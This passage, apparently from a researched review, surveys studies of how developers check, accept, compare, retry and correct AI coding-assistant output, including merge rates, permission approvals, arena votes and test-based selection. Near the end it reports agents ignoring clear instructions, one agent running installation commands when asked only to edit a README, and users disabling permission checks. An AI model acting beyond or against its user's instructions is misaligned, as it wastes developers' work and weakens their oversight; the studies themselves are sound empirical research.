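The 98% is true almost by definition, since deferring here means accepting first. The 80% is less certain, because the paper's text gives 70%, but the gap between the top two rows and the rest is large with either figure. Programmers who were busy with something else rejected nearly every suggestion, presumably including some good ones.

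Programmers accepted about 350 suggestions, including 61 (roughly one in six) that they had not yet properly checked. They later edited 53% of those 61, compared with 18% of the suggestions they had checked first.

Sometimes a programmer's only practical choice is to accept a suggestion and check it later. In one session, Copilot suggested a class for logistic regression, a statistical method, one line at a time. One line used a function called `cost` that Copilot didn't suggest until several lines later, so the programmer couldn't judge the earlier line until the rest had arrived. The suggestions that programmers put off checking weren't noticeably longer than the others, so length alone doesn't explain why they waited.

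After deferring a suggestion, programmers checked the code next 53% of the time. Including this later checking raised the average time spent checking a deferred suggestion from about 3 seconds to 15. The rest of the time they did something else next, and the study doesn't establish how often they came back to the code.

Even checking first didn't always settle the matter. Programmers took a second look at 19% of the suggestions they had already checked before accepting.

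These findings all come from 21 people at one organisation working on short tasks, and 11 of them had never used Copilot before. More experienced users might defer less because they know what to expect, or more because they trust the tool.

### Judging an agent's work in conversation

When an agent saves its edits straight to the project, developers normally check them afterwards. They also have to judge a whole change, which may affect several files, instead of a few lines at the cursor.

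Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Programming by Chat*, studied how developers respond to chat-based coding assistants. They collected 11,579 Cursor and GitHub Copilot chat sessions from public repositories where developers had saved their chat histories alongside their code. The sessions ran from September 2024 to March 2026 and contained 74,998 messages from 899 developers. GPT-5 mini labelled each message's purpose, and its labels agreed reasonably well with human labels on a sample of 400.

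| Purpose of the message | Share of messages |
|---|---|
| Change or refine existing code | 24.8% |
| Describe something that isn't working | 14.8% |
| Paste an error log | 8.8% |
| Correct the assistant for missing the point | 7.2% |
| Ask for something new | 5.9% |
| Tell the assistant to continue | 5.5% |
| Ask the assistant to check code or results | 4.0% |
| Confirm that something worked | 2.7% |

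A message could have more than one purpose, and the table leaves out some categories.

Developers rarely said they were satisfied. When they accepted a suggestion, they probably just moved on to the next request. Dissatisfaction is easier to see. Developers typically described what the program did, as in "table doesn't update until I refresh" or "Nope, still gray", and seldom asked what a particular piece of code was for.

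The 4.0% leaves out some of the checking that developers did. A developer who reports that a table doesn't update, for example, must have run the program and looked at it. But this kind of checking only finds visible faults, such as a wrong colour. It can miss a security hole or a mistake in a rarely used calculation, because the software can still appear to work.

Tang and colleagues worry about developers who ask the same assistant to diagnose a fault, explain the code and confirm that it works. If the assistant has misunderstood something, they may have no independent check that would reveal it.

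Developers varied in how closely they supervised the assistant. The researchers sorted the 4,864 sessions with at least four messages into six groups. In the largest group (24% of these sessions), developers kept refining the code. In another (9%), they gave instructions at the start and then mostly sent messages such as "continue". The groups overlapped a lot, so these percentages are approximate.

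The study can't provide an acceptance rate because the chat histories didn't consistently record when developers accepted or rejected edits. It also left out command-line agents such as Claude Code, which usually work with less supervision. Two-thirds of the repositories had only one contributor, so the developers often had nobody else to satisfy.

### How often projects merge agents' changes

When an agent's changes go to a project for approval, researchers can count how many of its pull requests get merged. *When AI Teammates Meet Code Review* (2026) found that projects had merged 71.5% of 33,596 pull requests from five agents and closed 21.6% without merging them. The other 6.9% were still open.

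The average hides large differences between agents. *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* reports these rates for the same number of pull requests.

| Agent | Share merged |
|---|---|
| OpenAI Codex | 82.6% |
| Cursor | 65.2% |
| Claude Code | 59.0% |
| Devin | 53.8% |
| GitHub Copilot | 43.0% |

Codex submitted 65% of the pull requests, so it dominates the total. Without it, the merge rate would be 51%.

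The ranking of agents by these rates isn't stable. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) estimated the probabilities with a statistical model and ranked Claude first at 84.3% and Codex second at 73.5%. Claude's figure comes from only 50 repositories, compared with 274 for Codex.

Developers may also filter some agents' work more than others'. If they look at changes first and submit only the good ones, the merge rate will be higher than if the agent submits everything. The median time to a decision was under an hour for Codex, 9 hours for Devin and 13 hours for Copilot. A decision within an hour could mean that the change was easy to review, or that hardly anyone reviewed it.

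Whether a pull request is merged also depends on the project. *Do AI Coding Agents Write Infrastructure as Code Like Humans?* (Barrak, Ksontini and Wehbe, 2026) examined 349,156 pull requests for code that sets up servers, networks and access permissions. Some came from developers' own accounts but contained traces of an agent, such as a note that Claude Code had generated the code. Overall, projects merged 87.4% of these "silent agent" pull requests and 78.9% of the human ones, but within the same repository, the silent-agent ones were 4.0 percentage points less likely to be merged.

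Both results can be true if agents are used more in projects that merge almost everything. Here is an invented example with two projects.

| | Project A | Project B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human changes merged | 95 of 100 (95%) | 60 of 100 (60%) | 155 of 200 (78%) |
| Agent changes merged | 182 of 200 (91%) | 14 of 25 (56%) | 196 of 225 (87%) |

The agents have a lower merge rate in each project but a higher one overall, because most of their changes go to the project that accepts changes more readily. A high merge rate may therefore reflect where people use an agent more than the quality of its code.

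Barrak and colleagues found a larger gap for agents that openly identified themselves. These agents' pull requests were 8.4 points less likely to be merged than human ones for the same type of change in the same repository. Reviewers may be harsher when they know an agent wrote the code, although the experiment at Microsoft found no such effect when a named colleague had used AI. Another explanation is that people who submit an agent's code under their own name have usually decided it's worth submitting.

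As with inline suggestions, the person behind the code seems to matter a lot. Yoshioka, Monno and colleagues (2026), in *Let's Make Every Pull Request Meaningful*, compared 64 features of 40,214 pull requests and found that the submitter's attributes were the main factor in the outcome for both human and agent contributions.

In *On Autopilot?* (2026), contributors who had already written much of a project's code had more success than newcomers when working without AI, but less when working with it. Without AI, projects merged 89.7% of pull requests from the top half of contributors by amount of code already written, and 78.4% from people who hadn't written any. With AI, the rates were 73% for established contributors and 84.8% for newcomers. Perhaps newcomers with AI tend to choose lenient projects.

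### Approving actions without reviewing them

Some agents also ask for permission while they work, for example before running a command. Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, approve 97% of these requests but reject 39% of the plans it presents for approval, according to the company's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

The same people are evidently willing to say no, so the 97% approval rate probably doesn't just reflect general trust in the agent. A plan arrives before the work starts, when changing direction is easy, and it describes what the developer will get. A permission request interrupts the work for approval of one step. Most of these steps are probably safe and routine, as Anthropic acknowledges, so a careful reviewer would also approve nearly all of them. We therefore can't tell from the approval rate alone how many people read the request first.

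But many users have chosen not to be asked for permission. A quarter of interactive sessions start with requests switched off, and 62% of users have either switched them off at some point or told the agent to stop asking about shell commands, which can change or delete files. Anthropic published these figures to explain why it was replacing most requests with an automatic check, so it had an interest in showing that manual approval wasn't working well.

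Experience seems to make people less inclined to approve each step. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, an article about an earlier Anthropic study, reports that new users let Claude Code run without any manual approvals in about 20% of sessions, and that the share rises as they use it more. They may have learned that the agent is reliable or grown tired of the interruptions. They can still review the finished code, and approving a command doesn't commit them to keeping the result.

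### Trust when the output is easy to check

Many developers say their trust in AI output depends on whether they can check it. Stack Overflow asked developers in its *Developer Survey 2026* (2026) how much they trust what AI tools and agents produce for them at work, and received 14,304 responses.

| Answer | Share |
|---|---|
| I trust it when I can easily verify the output | 48.0% |
| I trust it for many tasks, but not important work decisions | 16.3% |
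| I trust it for low-risk work tasks only | 16.3% |
| I do not trust it for most work tasks | 12.3% |
| I trust it for many tasks, including important work decisions | 6.6% |
| Not sure, or I do not use AI tools | 0.5% |

Stack Overflow's trust figures for 2025 and 2026 can't be compared, because the question changed. For 2026, Stack Overflow adds up the four answers that begin "I trust it" and says that 87% of respondents have some trust in AI output, "a huge increase from 31% last year". The 2025 survey asked about trust in the accuracy of AI output, and 46% of developers said they distrusted it, up 15 percentage points from 2024, according to The Letter Two's *Developer Confidence in AI Is Dropping, Even as Use Rises* (2025). A developer who thinks AI is often inaccurate could have expressed distrust in 2025 and chosen "I trust it when I can easily verify the output" in 2026 without changing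 their mind.

The respondents changed too. Stack Overflow's *Developers remain willing but reluctant to use AI* (2025) reports more than 49,000 respondents to the 2025 survey, while the 2026 survey had 30,903. Our World in Data notes that Stack Overflow also reworded its question about using AI, and that frequent visitors to the site are more likely to see the survey. Trust may well have risen as the tools improved, but these two surveys can't show by how much.

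The most popular answer, ease of checking, does fit how projects treat different kinds of work from agents. In *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?*, projects merged 84% of agents' documentation changes but only 55% of those meant to improve performance. A maintainer can check most documentation by reading it, whereas checking that a program has become faster means running it under realistic conditions and making sure nothing else has broken. Documentation is also less risky to get wrong, so the difference could reflect the lower risk as much as the ease of checking.

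## How do developers choose among several proposed solutions?

An assistant can propose several solutions to the same task, together or one after another. Each extra solution makes it more likely that at least one works, but the developer still has to pick one that works.

### What extra attempts are worth

Suppose each attempt has a 50% chance of being correct and the attempts are independent. Three attempts all fail with probability 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 12.5%, so at least one is correct 87.5% of the time. But a developer who can't tell which attempts are correct still has only a 50% chance of picking a correct one, and has more code to read.

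Real attempts aren't independent. If a request is ambiguous, the model may misread it the same way every time. In the table below, each attempt is still correct 50% of the time overall, but on some tasks every attempt fails.

| Tasks on which every attempt fails | Chance that an attempt is correct on the other tasks | At least one of three correct, over all tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% | 87.5% |
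| 20% | 62.5% | 75.8% |
| 40% | 83.3% | 59.7% |
| 50% | 100% | 50% |

In the last row, even a perfect judge gains nothing from the second and third attempts.

A model's repeated attempts at a task can be very similar. In *The Invisible Lottery*, Narula, Rafique and Bindschaedler (2026) tested five commercial models on 11 programming tasks that can each be solved with several algorithms. They sent each prompt to each model, usually five times, with the randomness setting at zero. The repeats used more than one identifiable algorithm in only 16.5% of the 5,674 combinations of model and prompt. A higher randomness setting would presumably produce more variety.

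Irrelevant details in the prompt also reduced the variety of solutions. On one task, 35% of solutions used a particular memory-saving method when the prompt had no added context. Adding a meaningless detail, such as a team name or project code, raised the share to between 68% and 84%. Solutions that use the same algorithm probably share more bugs than solutions that work differently, though they can still have different bugs.

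### Can developers pick the correct one?

The most direct evidence comes from *Learning Code Preference via Synthetic Evolution* (Liu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024), in which 18 developers compared pairs of solutions. In 660 pairs, only one solution was correct. Other pairs differed in speed or security. Three developers judged each pair, and the researchers used the majority's choice.

Between 15.1% and 40.3% of the pairs remained unsolved, depending on the property. Random guessing would get 50% wrong, so on the hardest property the developers did only slightly better than chance. Yet none of them reported low confidence on any of the three properties. They were "very" confident about correctness more often than about the other two, partly because, according to their notes, they could test by hand whether code worked but found speed and security harder to assess.

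These error rates can be used to estimate how much a second attempt might help. If two independent attempts each have a 50% chance of being correct, both are correct 25% of the time and exactly one is correct 50% of the time. A developer who picks the right one from a mixed pair 84.9% of the time, the best rate in the study, would end up with correct code about 67% of the time (25% + 50% × 0.849), compared with 75% for a developer who always picked the right one.

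A developer working alone would probably gain less, because the study's rates come from three people who each spent an average of 6.8 minutes on a correctness pair and about nine minutes on a speed or security pair. Copilot Arena's users, choosing between completions while they worked, took a median of seven seconds.

The comparison was also easier in some ways than a real choice. One solution in every pair was clearly better, whereas an assistant can offer two that are both wrong. In the correctness pairs, a person had written the correct solution and a model the incorrect one, so differences in style may have revealed some of the answers.

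Liu and colleagues also asked which solution developers would rather use when there was no known right answer. For each of 309 tasks, they generated eight solutions with one model and kept the two whose text differed most. Three developers again judged each pair, and they could skip any they considered a tie. The final set excluded pairs with conflicting preferences and contained only 145, which suggests that developers often don't agree on a favourite even when two solutions look very different.

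### Choosing between completions in the editor

Copilot Arena records developers' choices among proposed solutions during ordinary work. Chi and colleagues based its layout on how Git, a tool for tracking versions of code, stacks two versions of the same passage.

The top completion got 86% of the votes, perhaps partly because choosing the bottom one takes an extra key press. Developers who chose the bottom completion took longer when the two were more alike, which suggests that they were comparing them. Those who chose the top one showed no such pattern, and some of them may have read only that completion and found it good enough. An answer's position had no detectable effect in the forum experiment by Figl and colleagues, but participants there had to read every answer.

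Chi and colleagues randomized the order of completions, which protects the ranking from the preference for the top completion, but the models still look more alike than they are. Bradley-Terry estimates imply that the best of the ten models would win only about 55% of votes against the worst, whereas the top completion wins 86%. Adding a term for position, which the published ranking lacks, would raise the best model's share to roughly 61%, assuming that position affects every comparison equally.

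Developers also tended to choose longer completions. Adjusting for length and response time changed the order of a few models in the middle of the ranking, but the broad tiers stayed the same.

Offering two completions takes longer, because the assistant can't show either until the slower model finishes. Developers were less likely to choose either completion when the wait was longer. The researchers cut the median wait from 1.61 seconds to 1.07 by favouring faster pairs of models.

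Copilot Arena served over 4.5 million suggestions and collected 11,604 votes, so developers chose a completion from fewer than one in a hundred pairs. They probably never looked at many of the other pairs. The votes therefore cover only the rare cases in which a developer wanted one of the completions.

### Voting after running the code

BigCodeArena lets people try two solutions before choosing between them. A user asks for a program in a chat, and two anonymous models each write one. The platform runs both programs and shows the results, such as web pages or games, side by side. It waits until both are ready, so a faster model gets no advantage. The user can interact with each program and edit its code, then vote for one, declare a tie or say that both are bad.

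The platform collected 14,123 conversations with ten models over five months, starting in February 2025. They came from more than 500 internet addresses, and the users included 15 volunteers recruited for their programming expertise. The researchers removed conversations with fewer than two turns and those in which no code ran, which left 4,731 votes.

To check the quality of the votes, *BigCodeArena* had two experienced programmers judge a random sample of 470 conversations. The programmers didn't know how the original users had voted, and they had up to ten minutes to run and try out both programs.

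| Comparison | Agreement | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|
| First expert and original voters | 80.4% | 0.61 |
| Second expert and original voters | 86.0% | 0.72 |
| The two experts | 83.2% | 0.67 |

Kappa corrects for agreement expected by chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. The experts agreed with the original voters about as often as they agreed with each other, so careless voting doesn't seem to be a big problem. Many disagreements were over pairs in which both programs worked but handled input or errors differently.

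Users can agree on which program is better even when that program has mistakes. Of the recorded interactions with the programs, 72% lasted 30 seconds or less, which is long enough to see that a button does nothing but probably not to find a mistake that appears only with unusual input. Web design made up 36% of the requests and games another 16%, so people could judge the results of a lot of the code by looking.

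The researchers also tested 15 AI models as judges. Each model had to predict whether people had preferred the first program, preferred the second or had no preference. It did this once with only the code and once with execution results, such as error messages and screenshots.

| AI judge | Agreement with voters, code only | Agreement with voters, code and results |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 58.7% | 66.2% |
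| GPT-4o | 54.6% | 63.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 56.7% | 62.3% |
| InternVL3-78B | 57.3% | 46.8% |

Thirteen of the 15 AI judges agreed with voters more often when they had the results. The other two, both versions of InternVL3, did much worse. The gains were largest for diagrams and games, where a screenshot shows a lot that is hard to work out from code. These models date from 2025 or earlier, and they saw only the opening screen of each program, while the voters could click through it.

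*BigCodeArena* argues that people need to run code to judge it reliably, but it never had the same people vote with and without running it. The experiment with AI judges can't show whether running code makes votes more reliable, because it measured how often the judges agreed with voters who had seen the programs run. A judge with the same information should agree with those voters more often, whether or not their votes were right. To measure the effect on people, researchers could randomly assign some voters to see only the code and then test the programs each group chose.

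Weak evidence suggests that running the code brings votes closer to test results. BigCodeArena's model ranking had a correlation of 0.43 with BigCodeBench, a benchmark that runs tests. Copilot Arena's ranking had a correlation of at most 0.10 with any of three such benchmarks, including BigCodeBench. But the two platforms also differed in their models, users and tasks, and each ranked only ten models.

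### Do people prefer code that follows instructions?

Two solutions can both work while only one does the job in the way the developer asked. Zhong, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-IF*, looked at whether this affects people's preferences. They compiled 30 instructions that a program can check automatically, such as keeping every line under a certain length or limiting the number of branches in a function. They then measured how often each of 31 models passed a benchmark's tests and how often it followed one added instruction. They combined the two percentages into a single score:

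$$\text{score} = \alpha \times \text{instructions followed} + (1 - \alpha) \times \text{tests passed}$$

The weight α runs from 0, where only correctness counts, to 1, where only instruction following counts. On everyday programming tasks, o4-mini passed the tests slightly more often than Claude 4 Opus (52.3% against 51.1%) but followed the instruction less often (84.8% against 88.8%). With α at 0.4, Claude 4 Opus has the higher combined score (66.1 against 65.3).

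The researchers compared these scores with the models' ratings on LMArena (formerly Chatbot Arena), which had collected over 800,000 votes on coding answers. Combining correctness and instruction-following matched the ratings better than using either alone. For everyday tasks, the best weight for instruction-following was 0.4 when they compared the ratings themselves and 0.7 when they compared only the models' ranking. Alone, instruction-following predicted the ranking better than correctness did on everyday tasks, but correctness was the better predictor on programming-contest problems.

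Zhong and colleagues also tried weights of 0 and 1, which each use one measure alone, so the best mixture could not have done worse than either measure. The size of the improvement therefore matters, and they describe it as a clear margin. The gap between 0.4 and 0.7 suggests that the best weight is uncertain.

The study also compared whole models, not individual choices, and LMArena's voters hadn't specifically asked models to follow these 30 instructions. Models that follow instructions well may have other strengths that voters notice, such as clearer explanations. So the result is consistent with people choosing code partly for how well it follows instructions, but it doesn't show that they do.

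Following more instructions can also make code less likely to work. When the researchers added five instructions one at a time to the everyday tasks, the share of solutions that passed the tests fell by an average of 9.3% in relative terms. A developer who picks the solution that best follows a list of style rules could therefore pick one that fails.

### Showing how solutions differ

Most chat assistants show one answer at a time, which makes comparison difficult. *Navigating Complexity in Software Engineering* (Treude, 2023) presents GPTCompare, a prototype that displays five solutions together and colours the differences. Text that all five share is black, and other text is a brighter blue the fewer solutions it appears in.

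One of the paper's examples is a request for a function that returns the largest number in a list. Two of the five solutions use Python's built-in `max` function, and the other three check the numbers one by one. The coloring makes this difference easy to see. A developer who saw only one of the longer solutions might not have thought of using `max`.

The fifth solution in the example also has a bug that the colours alone don't make clear. It starts with a maximum of 0 and replaces it whenever it finds a larger number, so it wrongly returns 0 if every number in the list is negative. Treude singles out a different part of this solution as unique, a harmless comment giving the output for a sample list. The colours show which text is unusual, but the developer still has to work out whether it matters. Because the prototype compares individual characters, even a renamed variable counts as a difference.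 Treude suggests that comparing larger units of code might work better.

The prototype had no user study. In an earlier project, described in *Quality Estimation & Interpretability for Code Translation* (2020), 11 software engineers gave feedback in hour-long interviews on prototypes for translating Java into Python. The designs included pop-up menus of alternative translations and red highlighting where the model was less confident. Interviews like these can reveal whether engineers like a design, but not whether it helps them choose working code. There is little direct evidence on that question.

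Some of the most important differences between solutions are hard to see in the code's text. In experiments by Narula and colleagues, solutions could pass the same ordinary tests but use very different amounts of time or memory. The researchers added two stress tests. One required the 36th Fibonacci number within a second, and the other used a data structure 2,000 levels deep. Of 2,775 solutions that used simple recursion, in which a function repeatedly calls itself, 26.5% failed these tests. A label such as "slow for large inputs" would probably be more useful than colored characters to a developer choosing between solutions.

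Developers can also modify the solutions before accepting them. In *Better Together?* (2022), 32 professional engineers translated code from Java to Python with and without AI translations. Their code was better with the AI translations, even though these contained errors, and 59% of the engineers improved on them. A developer with several solutions could similarly combine the best parts of each, but would have to check that the parts work together.

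### Letting generated tests choose

Developers can automate some of the choosing by running every solution on the same tests. In the largest-number example, one test with the list `[-5, -2]` would expose the faulty solution. If nobody has written any tests, the model can generate them, but they may also be wrong.

*B^4* (Chen, Hong and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the problem with four solutions and five tests for a function that adds two numbers. The functions and tests below are invented, but give the same pattern of passes and failures as those in the paper. Two of the solutions are correct, and the last two tests are wrong.

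| Generated test | `a + b` (two solutions) | `a * b` (one solution) | `a - b` (one solution) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 give 3 | Pass | Fail | Fail |
| 2 and 2 give 4 | Pass | Pass | Fail |
| 0 and 0 give 0 | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| −2 and 2 give −4 | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| 3 and 4 give 12 | Fail | Pass | Fail |
| **Tests passed** | **3** | **4** | **2** |
| **Solutions × tests passed** | **6** | **4** | **2** |

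In this example, picking the solution that passes the most tests would select multiplication. An existing method called CodeT instead groups solutions that pass the same tests and multiplies the number of solutions in each group by the number of tests they pass, which gives addition the highest score. But CodeT depends on correct solutions being common enough. If two of the four solutions had used multiplication and only one had used addition, multiplication would have scored 8 and addition 3.

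Chen and colleagues propose a third method, B⁴, which uses the whole pattern of passes and failures to estimate which solutions and tests are most likely to be correct. They compared the methods on problems for which a model had produced both correct and incorrect solutions. The table gives the percentage of the time each method picked a correct solution. The range for B⁴ covers three versions with different settings.

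| Model and benchmark | Random choice | Most tests passed | CodeT | B⁴ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeGen, HumanEval | 32.5 | 28.6 | 51.5 | 56.8–58.0 |
| DeepSeek-Coder, HumanEval | 65.3 | 58.2 | 79.2 | 78.5–80.5 |
| Codex, HumanEval | 39.2 | 57.8 | 71.7 | 70.6–73.1 |
| Codex, APPS competition problems | 7.9 | 16.8 | 17.3 | 23.1–25.2 |

In the first two rows, picking the solution that passed the most tests was worse than picking at random. Generating more solutions can make this rule even less reliable, because each extra incorrect solution might pass more tests than the correct ones. CodeT and B⁴ did much better than chance, but on the competition problems even B⁴ picked an incorrect solution about three-quarters of the time, although a correct one was always available. The models used are several generations old, and current ones probably write better solutions and tests.

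A better model can still make the same mistake in its solutions and its tests. B⁴ works best when incorrect solutions rarely pass incorrect tests, and in this study the same model wrote both. If a model misreads a request for a sum as a request for a product, it may write code that multiplies and tests that expect multiplication. The code would then pass, and generating more solutions or running more of the model's tests might not reveal the mistake.

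## When do developers ask for another attempt, and when do they give up?

After rejecting a suggestion, a developer can regenerate it, change the prompt or write the code by hand, and the right choice depends on why the suggestion failed. Regenerating may help if the model happened to produce a bad output, but it usually won't help if the prompt left out necessary information.

### What regeneration changes

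A language model writes code one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, it gives every possible next token a probability, and the software picks one at random according to those probabilities. A different choice early on can lead to a completely different function. Regeneration repeats the process from the same prompt, so the random choices change but the model has no more information than before.

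A setting called temperature controls how much the output varies. If the model gives token *i* a score of z<sub>i</sub>, the token's probability at temperature *T* is

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Suppose only two tokens are plausible, with probabilities of 80% and 20% at a temperature of 1. At a temperature of 2, the probabilities become 67% and 33%, and at 0.5 they become 94% and 6%. At temperatures close to zero, the software nearly always picks the more likely token, so regenerating tends to return much the same code. A higher temperature makes the next attempt more likely to differ, but it can also introduce mistakes in parts that were right the first time.

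*The Programmer's Assistant* (Ross, Martinez and colleagues, 2023) describes an early retry button. The prototype, built at IBM, put a chat window beside a code editor and used Codex, an OpenAI model for code. Pressing "try again" removed the assistant's last reply from the text sent to the model and ran the model again at a higher temperature. Removing the reply matters because a chat model uses the earlier conversation as input and may repeat or build on a bad answer left in it.

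Only 14 of the 42 participants used the "try again" button, 63 times in total. Some used it after a clearly wrong answer, and others to see alternatives. About 180 of the participants' 910 requests for help with a task got a wrong, incomplete or otherwise unsatisfactory response, so they retried after at most about a third of those responses. One participant often forgot that the button existed. The prototype also couldn't run code, so others may not have noticed that an answer was wrong.

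Retrying didn't always produce a new answer, even at the higher temperature. One participant was annoyed to get the same response again. Another kept getting the same irrelevant answer until they pressed "start over", which cleared the whole conversation. The earlier conversation had probably caused the problem, and "try again" removed only the last reply.

Another attempt is unlikely to help when the model lacks information it needs. Suppose a developer asks for a function that totals sales by year, and their company's financial year starts in April. If neither the prompt nor the code mentions April, the model will probably use calendar years every time. A new attempt could be right only by luck, but the developer could fix the request by adding a few words about the April start.

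### What developers did after rejecting an edit

The best evidence on what developers do after a failed prompt comes from *Prompting LLMs for Code Editing* (Nam, Omran and colleagues, 2025). The paper studied Transform Code, a feature of Google's internal code editor. A developer selects some code, types a short instruction such as "simplify this", and sees the proposed edit as a diff. They can accept it, discard it or press a retry button.

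The researchers used four weeks of logs from early 2025, from developers who had used the feature at least 24 times that month. They looked at what each developer did next in the same part of the code within ten minutes of accepting or rejecting an edit.

| Next action | After rejecting an edit | After accepting an edit |
|---|---|---|
| Type | 33.5% | 28.7% |
| Ask Transform Code again | 24.3% | 11.9% |
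| Delete | 20.1% | 32.9% |
| Paste | 9.2% | 5.8% |
| Cut | 3.1% | 5.1% |

After a rejection, developers went back to editing by hand about two-thirds of the time and asked again about a quarter of the time. Among those who asked again, 22.2% then made another request.

The figures for accepted edits are harder to interpret. After accepting an edit, developers often deleted or typed something, which suggests they were adjusting the new code. But the percentages leave out developers who accepted an edit and moved elsewhere, so they don't show what share of accepted edits needed repair. A new request after an acceptance could also be for the next task, such as documenting a function that Transform Code had just written.

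Nam and colleagues measured how often developers sent exactly the same prompt again in two ways. In the first analysis, about 7% of roughly 100,000 requests were repeats, meaning they came within ten minutes of an identical request and concerned code no more than three lines away. One developer sent the same prompt up to 13 times. The second analysis covered roughly 108,000 pairs of consecutive requests made within ten minutes on similar code. The two prompts were identical in about 22,000 of these pairs, or 20%.

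The percentages differ because the 7% is a share of all requests, while the 20% is a share of only the cases in which a developer made another request in the same place. For example, if 350 out of 1,000 requests were follow-ups and 70 of those repeated the previous prompt, repeats would be 7% of all requests and 20% of follow-ups. But the percentages can't come from the same sample, because 100,000 requests can't form 108,000 consecutive pairs. The paper doesn't explain how the two samples are related.

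When developers retry a task, they probably leave the prompt unchanged more often than the 20% figure suggests. The researchers checked about 130 pairs by hand and found that around half were for different tasks, such as "rename this" followed by "add null check". If that applies to the 86,000 pairs whose prompts differed, about 43,000 were second attempts at the same task. Identical prompts would then account for about a third of second attempts (22,000 out of 65,000).

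Developers who changed the prompt usually changed only a few characters. Nam and colleagues suggest an "economics of prompting", in which developers weigh the effort of writing a better prompt against the expected benefit. But a small change can be well considered. Adding "from April" to the sales request, for example, supplies exactly the missing information.

### What the prompts left out

To find out why prompts failed, Nam and colleagues needed to know what edit each developer had wanted. Some developers had submitted their own corrected version. For others, the researchers found cases where someone had repeated a prompt, and they looked at the same code 30 minutes later. They checked these cases by hand to remove unrelated changes.

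They then gave a language model the original prompt, the surrounding code, the failed edit and the edit the developer had wanted, and asked it what the prompt lacked. Three researchers used its answers to sort 72 failures into five categories, and a failure could belong to two of them.

| Missing information | Failures | Example of a prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Specific details, such as a name, value or type | 28 | "fill result vector", without the type of vector |
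| How to make the change | 28 | "replace with read -r-p", without how to store the user's input |
| The developer's goal | 12 | "make it simpler", without what the code must still do |
| Background about the project | 11 | A request to add a library, without its location |
| Where to make the change | 6 | "surround values with #", without which values |

Regeneration could occasionally help with some of these. If a vector could have only two plausible types, a second attempt might well use the other one. A second attempt is much less likely to give the correct location of a library the model has never seen.

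The researchers considered only five of the 72 prompts complete. But almost any short prompt looks incomplete next to the finished code, because the code settles details the developer may not have thought about when writing the prompt. Those details would have helped the model, but the developer couldn't always have been expected to include them.

The language model also wrote an improved version of each prompt. Transform Code produced the desired edit from 43 of the 72 improved prompts, or 60%. This test is optimistic because the model had seen the desired edits when it wrote the prompts. Of the remaining 40%, some edits were hard to describe briefly, such as adding dozens of imports with no clear pattern, and others were beyond the ability of the model behind Transform Code.

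Nam and colleagues then built AutoPrompter, which improves a prompt without seeing the desired edit. It tries to infer what is missing from the original prompt, the failed edit and the surrounding code. In one case, the developer wrote "simplify this" and Transform Code changed what the code did. AutoPrompter rewrote the prompt as an instruction to "Replace the loop with a more concise list comprehension" (a compact way to build a list in Python), and the resulting edit kept the original behaviour.

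AutoPrompter writes several improved prompts. Letting it pick the most promising one fixed about 17% of the failures in a separate test set. Choosing the prompt whose edit differed most from the rejected edit fixed nine out of 33, or 27%, which makes sense because the developer had already turned down the first edit. When AutoPrompter could see the desired edit, the figure rose only to 37%.

The 27% improvement in correctness reported in the paper's summary is the share of failed edits that AutoPrompter fixed, since the test set contained only failures. If 30% of all edits failed and AutoPrompter fixed 27% of those, the overall success rate would rise from 70% to about 78%. With only 33 examples, the true share of failures it can fix could plausibly be from 15% to 44%.

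The evaluation also didn't compare AutoPrompter with simply resending the original prompt. AutoPrompter had several chances to produce a different edit, and resending the original prompt several times might have fixed some of the same failures. The test set included no successful edits, so the evaluation doesn't measure how often AutoPrompter would make a good prompt worse.

### Correcting an agent

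Agents can look up some missing information, and developers can save background information for them to reuse. In the chat histories Tang and colleagues collected for *Programming by Chat*, developers wrote plans and requirements in files and told the assistant to read them before starting work.

But agents rarely ask for missing information. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) analysed almost 18,000 agent sessions from public projects whose developers had agreed to share their logs. Claude Code stopped to ask a clarifying question in only about 3% of turns. Users interrupted it in 4.5% of turns and pushed back in about 46%, by correcting it, rejecting its work or reporting that something had failed.

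Much of this pushback supplied new information, as when a user pointed out a data field that the agent had overlooked. Sometimes, though, the request was already clear and repeating it was reasonable. One user asked for a change to a README file, which describes a project, and the agent started running installation commands. The user interrupted and resent the request word for word.

Users often intervened before the agent had changed any code. Presenting a finished plan made up 0.1% of the agents' recorded actions, but it was the last action before 14.7% of interruptions.

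In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) also looked at why developers had to correct agents. They combined chat histories with an earlier release of the SWE-chat data and found 16,118 breakdowns in 20,574 sessions. A language model labelled the causes, attributing 36% of breakdowns to the agent not following a clear instruction and only 15% to an incomplete or ambiguous instruction. It couldn't determine the cause of another 27%.

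Incomplete instructions mattered more when the agent had misunderstood what the developer wanted. In 44% of those breakdowns, the prompt had left out something important. For example, a developer who wanted separate pages asked for pagination, and the agent built a page that loaded more items as the user scrolled.

These results seem to conflict with the Google study, in which nearly every prompt lacked something, but the two studies used very different methods. Nam and colleagues compared failed prompts with the code developers eventually wanted, while Tang and colleagues relied on what developers said in the chat. The labels are also imperfect because the model agreed with human experts on the cause only 72% of the time.

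Neither set of logs can show how often developers give up on an agent. Tang and colleagues could see a resolution in only 9% of breakdowns. In 91% of those resolutions, the agent fixed the problem after the developer pushed back, and in 5.5% the developer said they had taken over. The 5.5% excludes developers who fixed the code themselves without saying so. SWE-chat also misses sessions in which the user abandoned all of the agent's work.

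That gap could make agents look more successful than they are. A language model gave the sessions in SWE-chat an average success score of 73 out of 100. Baumann and colleagues calculate that if a further 20% of all sessions had been abandoned and scored zero, the average would be 59.

### Giving up on ChatGPT

Watching people work can reveal cases of giving up that logs miss. In *Should I Give Up Now?*, Tie, Yao and colleagues (2026) asked 21 students and five professional developers to recreate a web page with ChatGPT's help. The task had 13 parts, from inserting a profile picture to building a form that saved its contents. The students used GPT-4 and the professionals used GPT-4o. Participants had no time limit and could also search the web.

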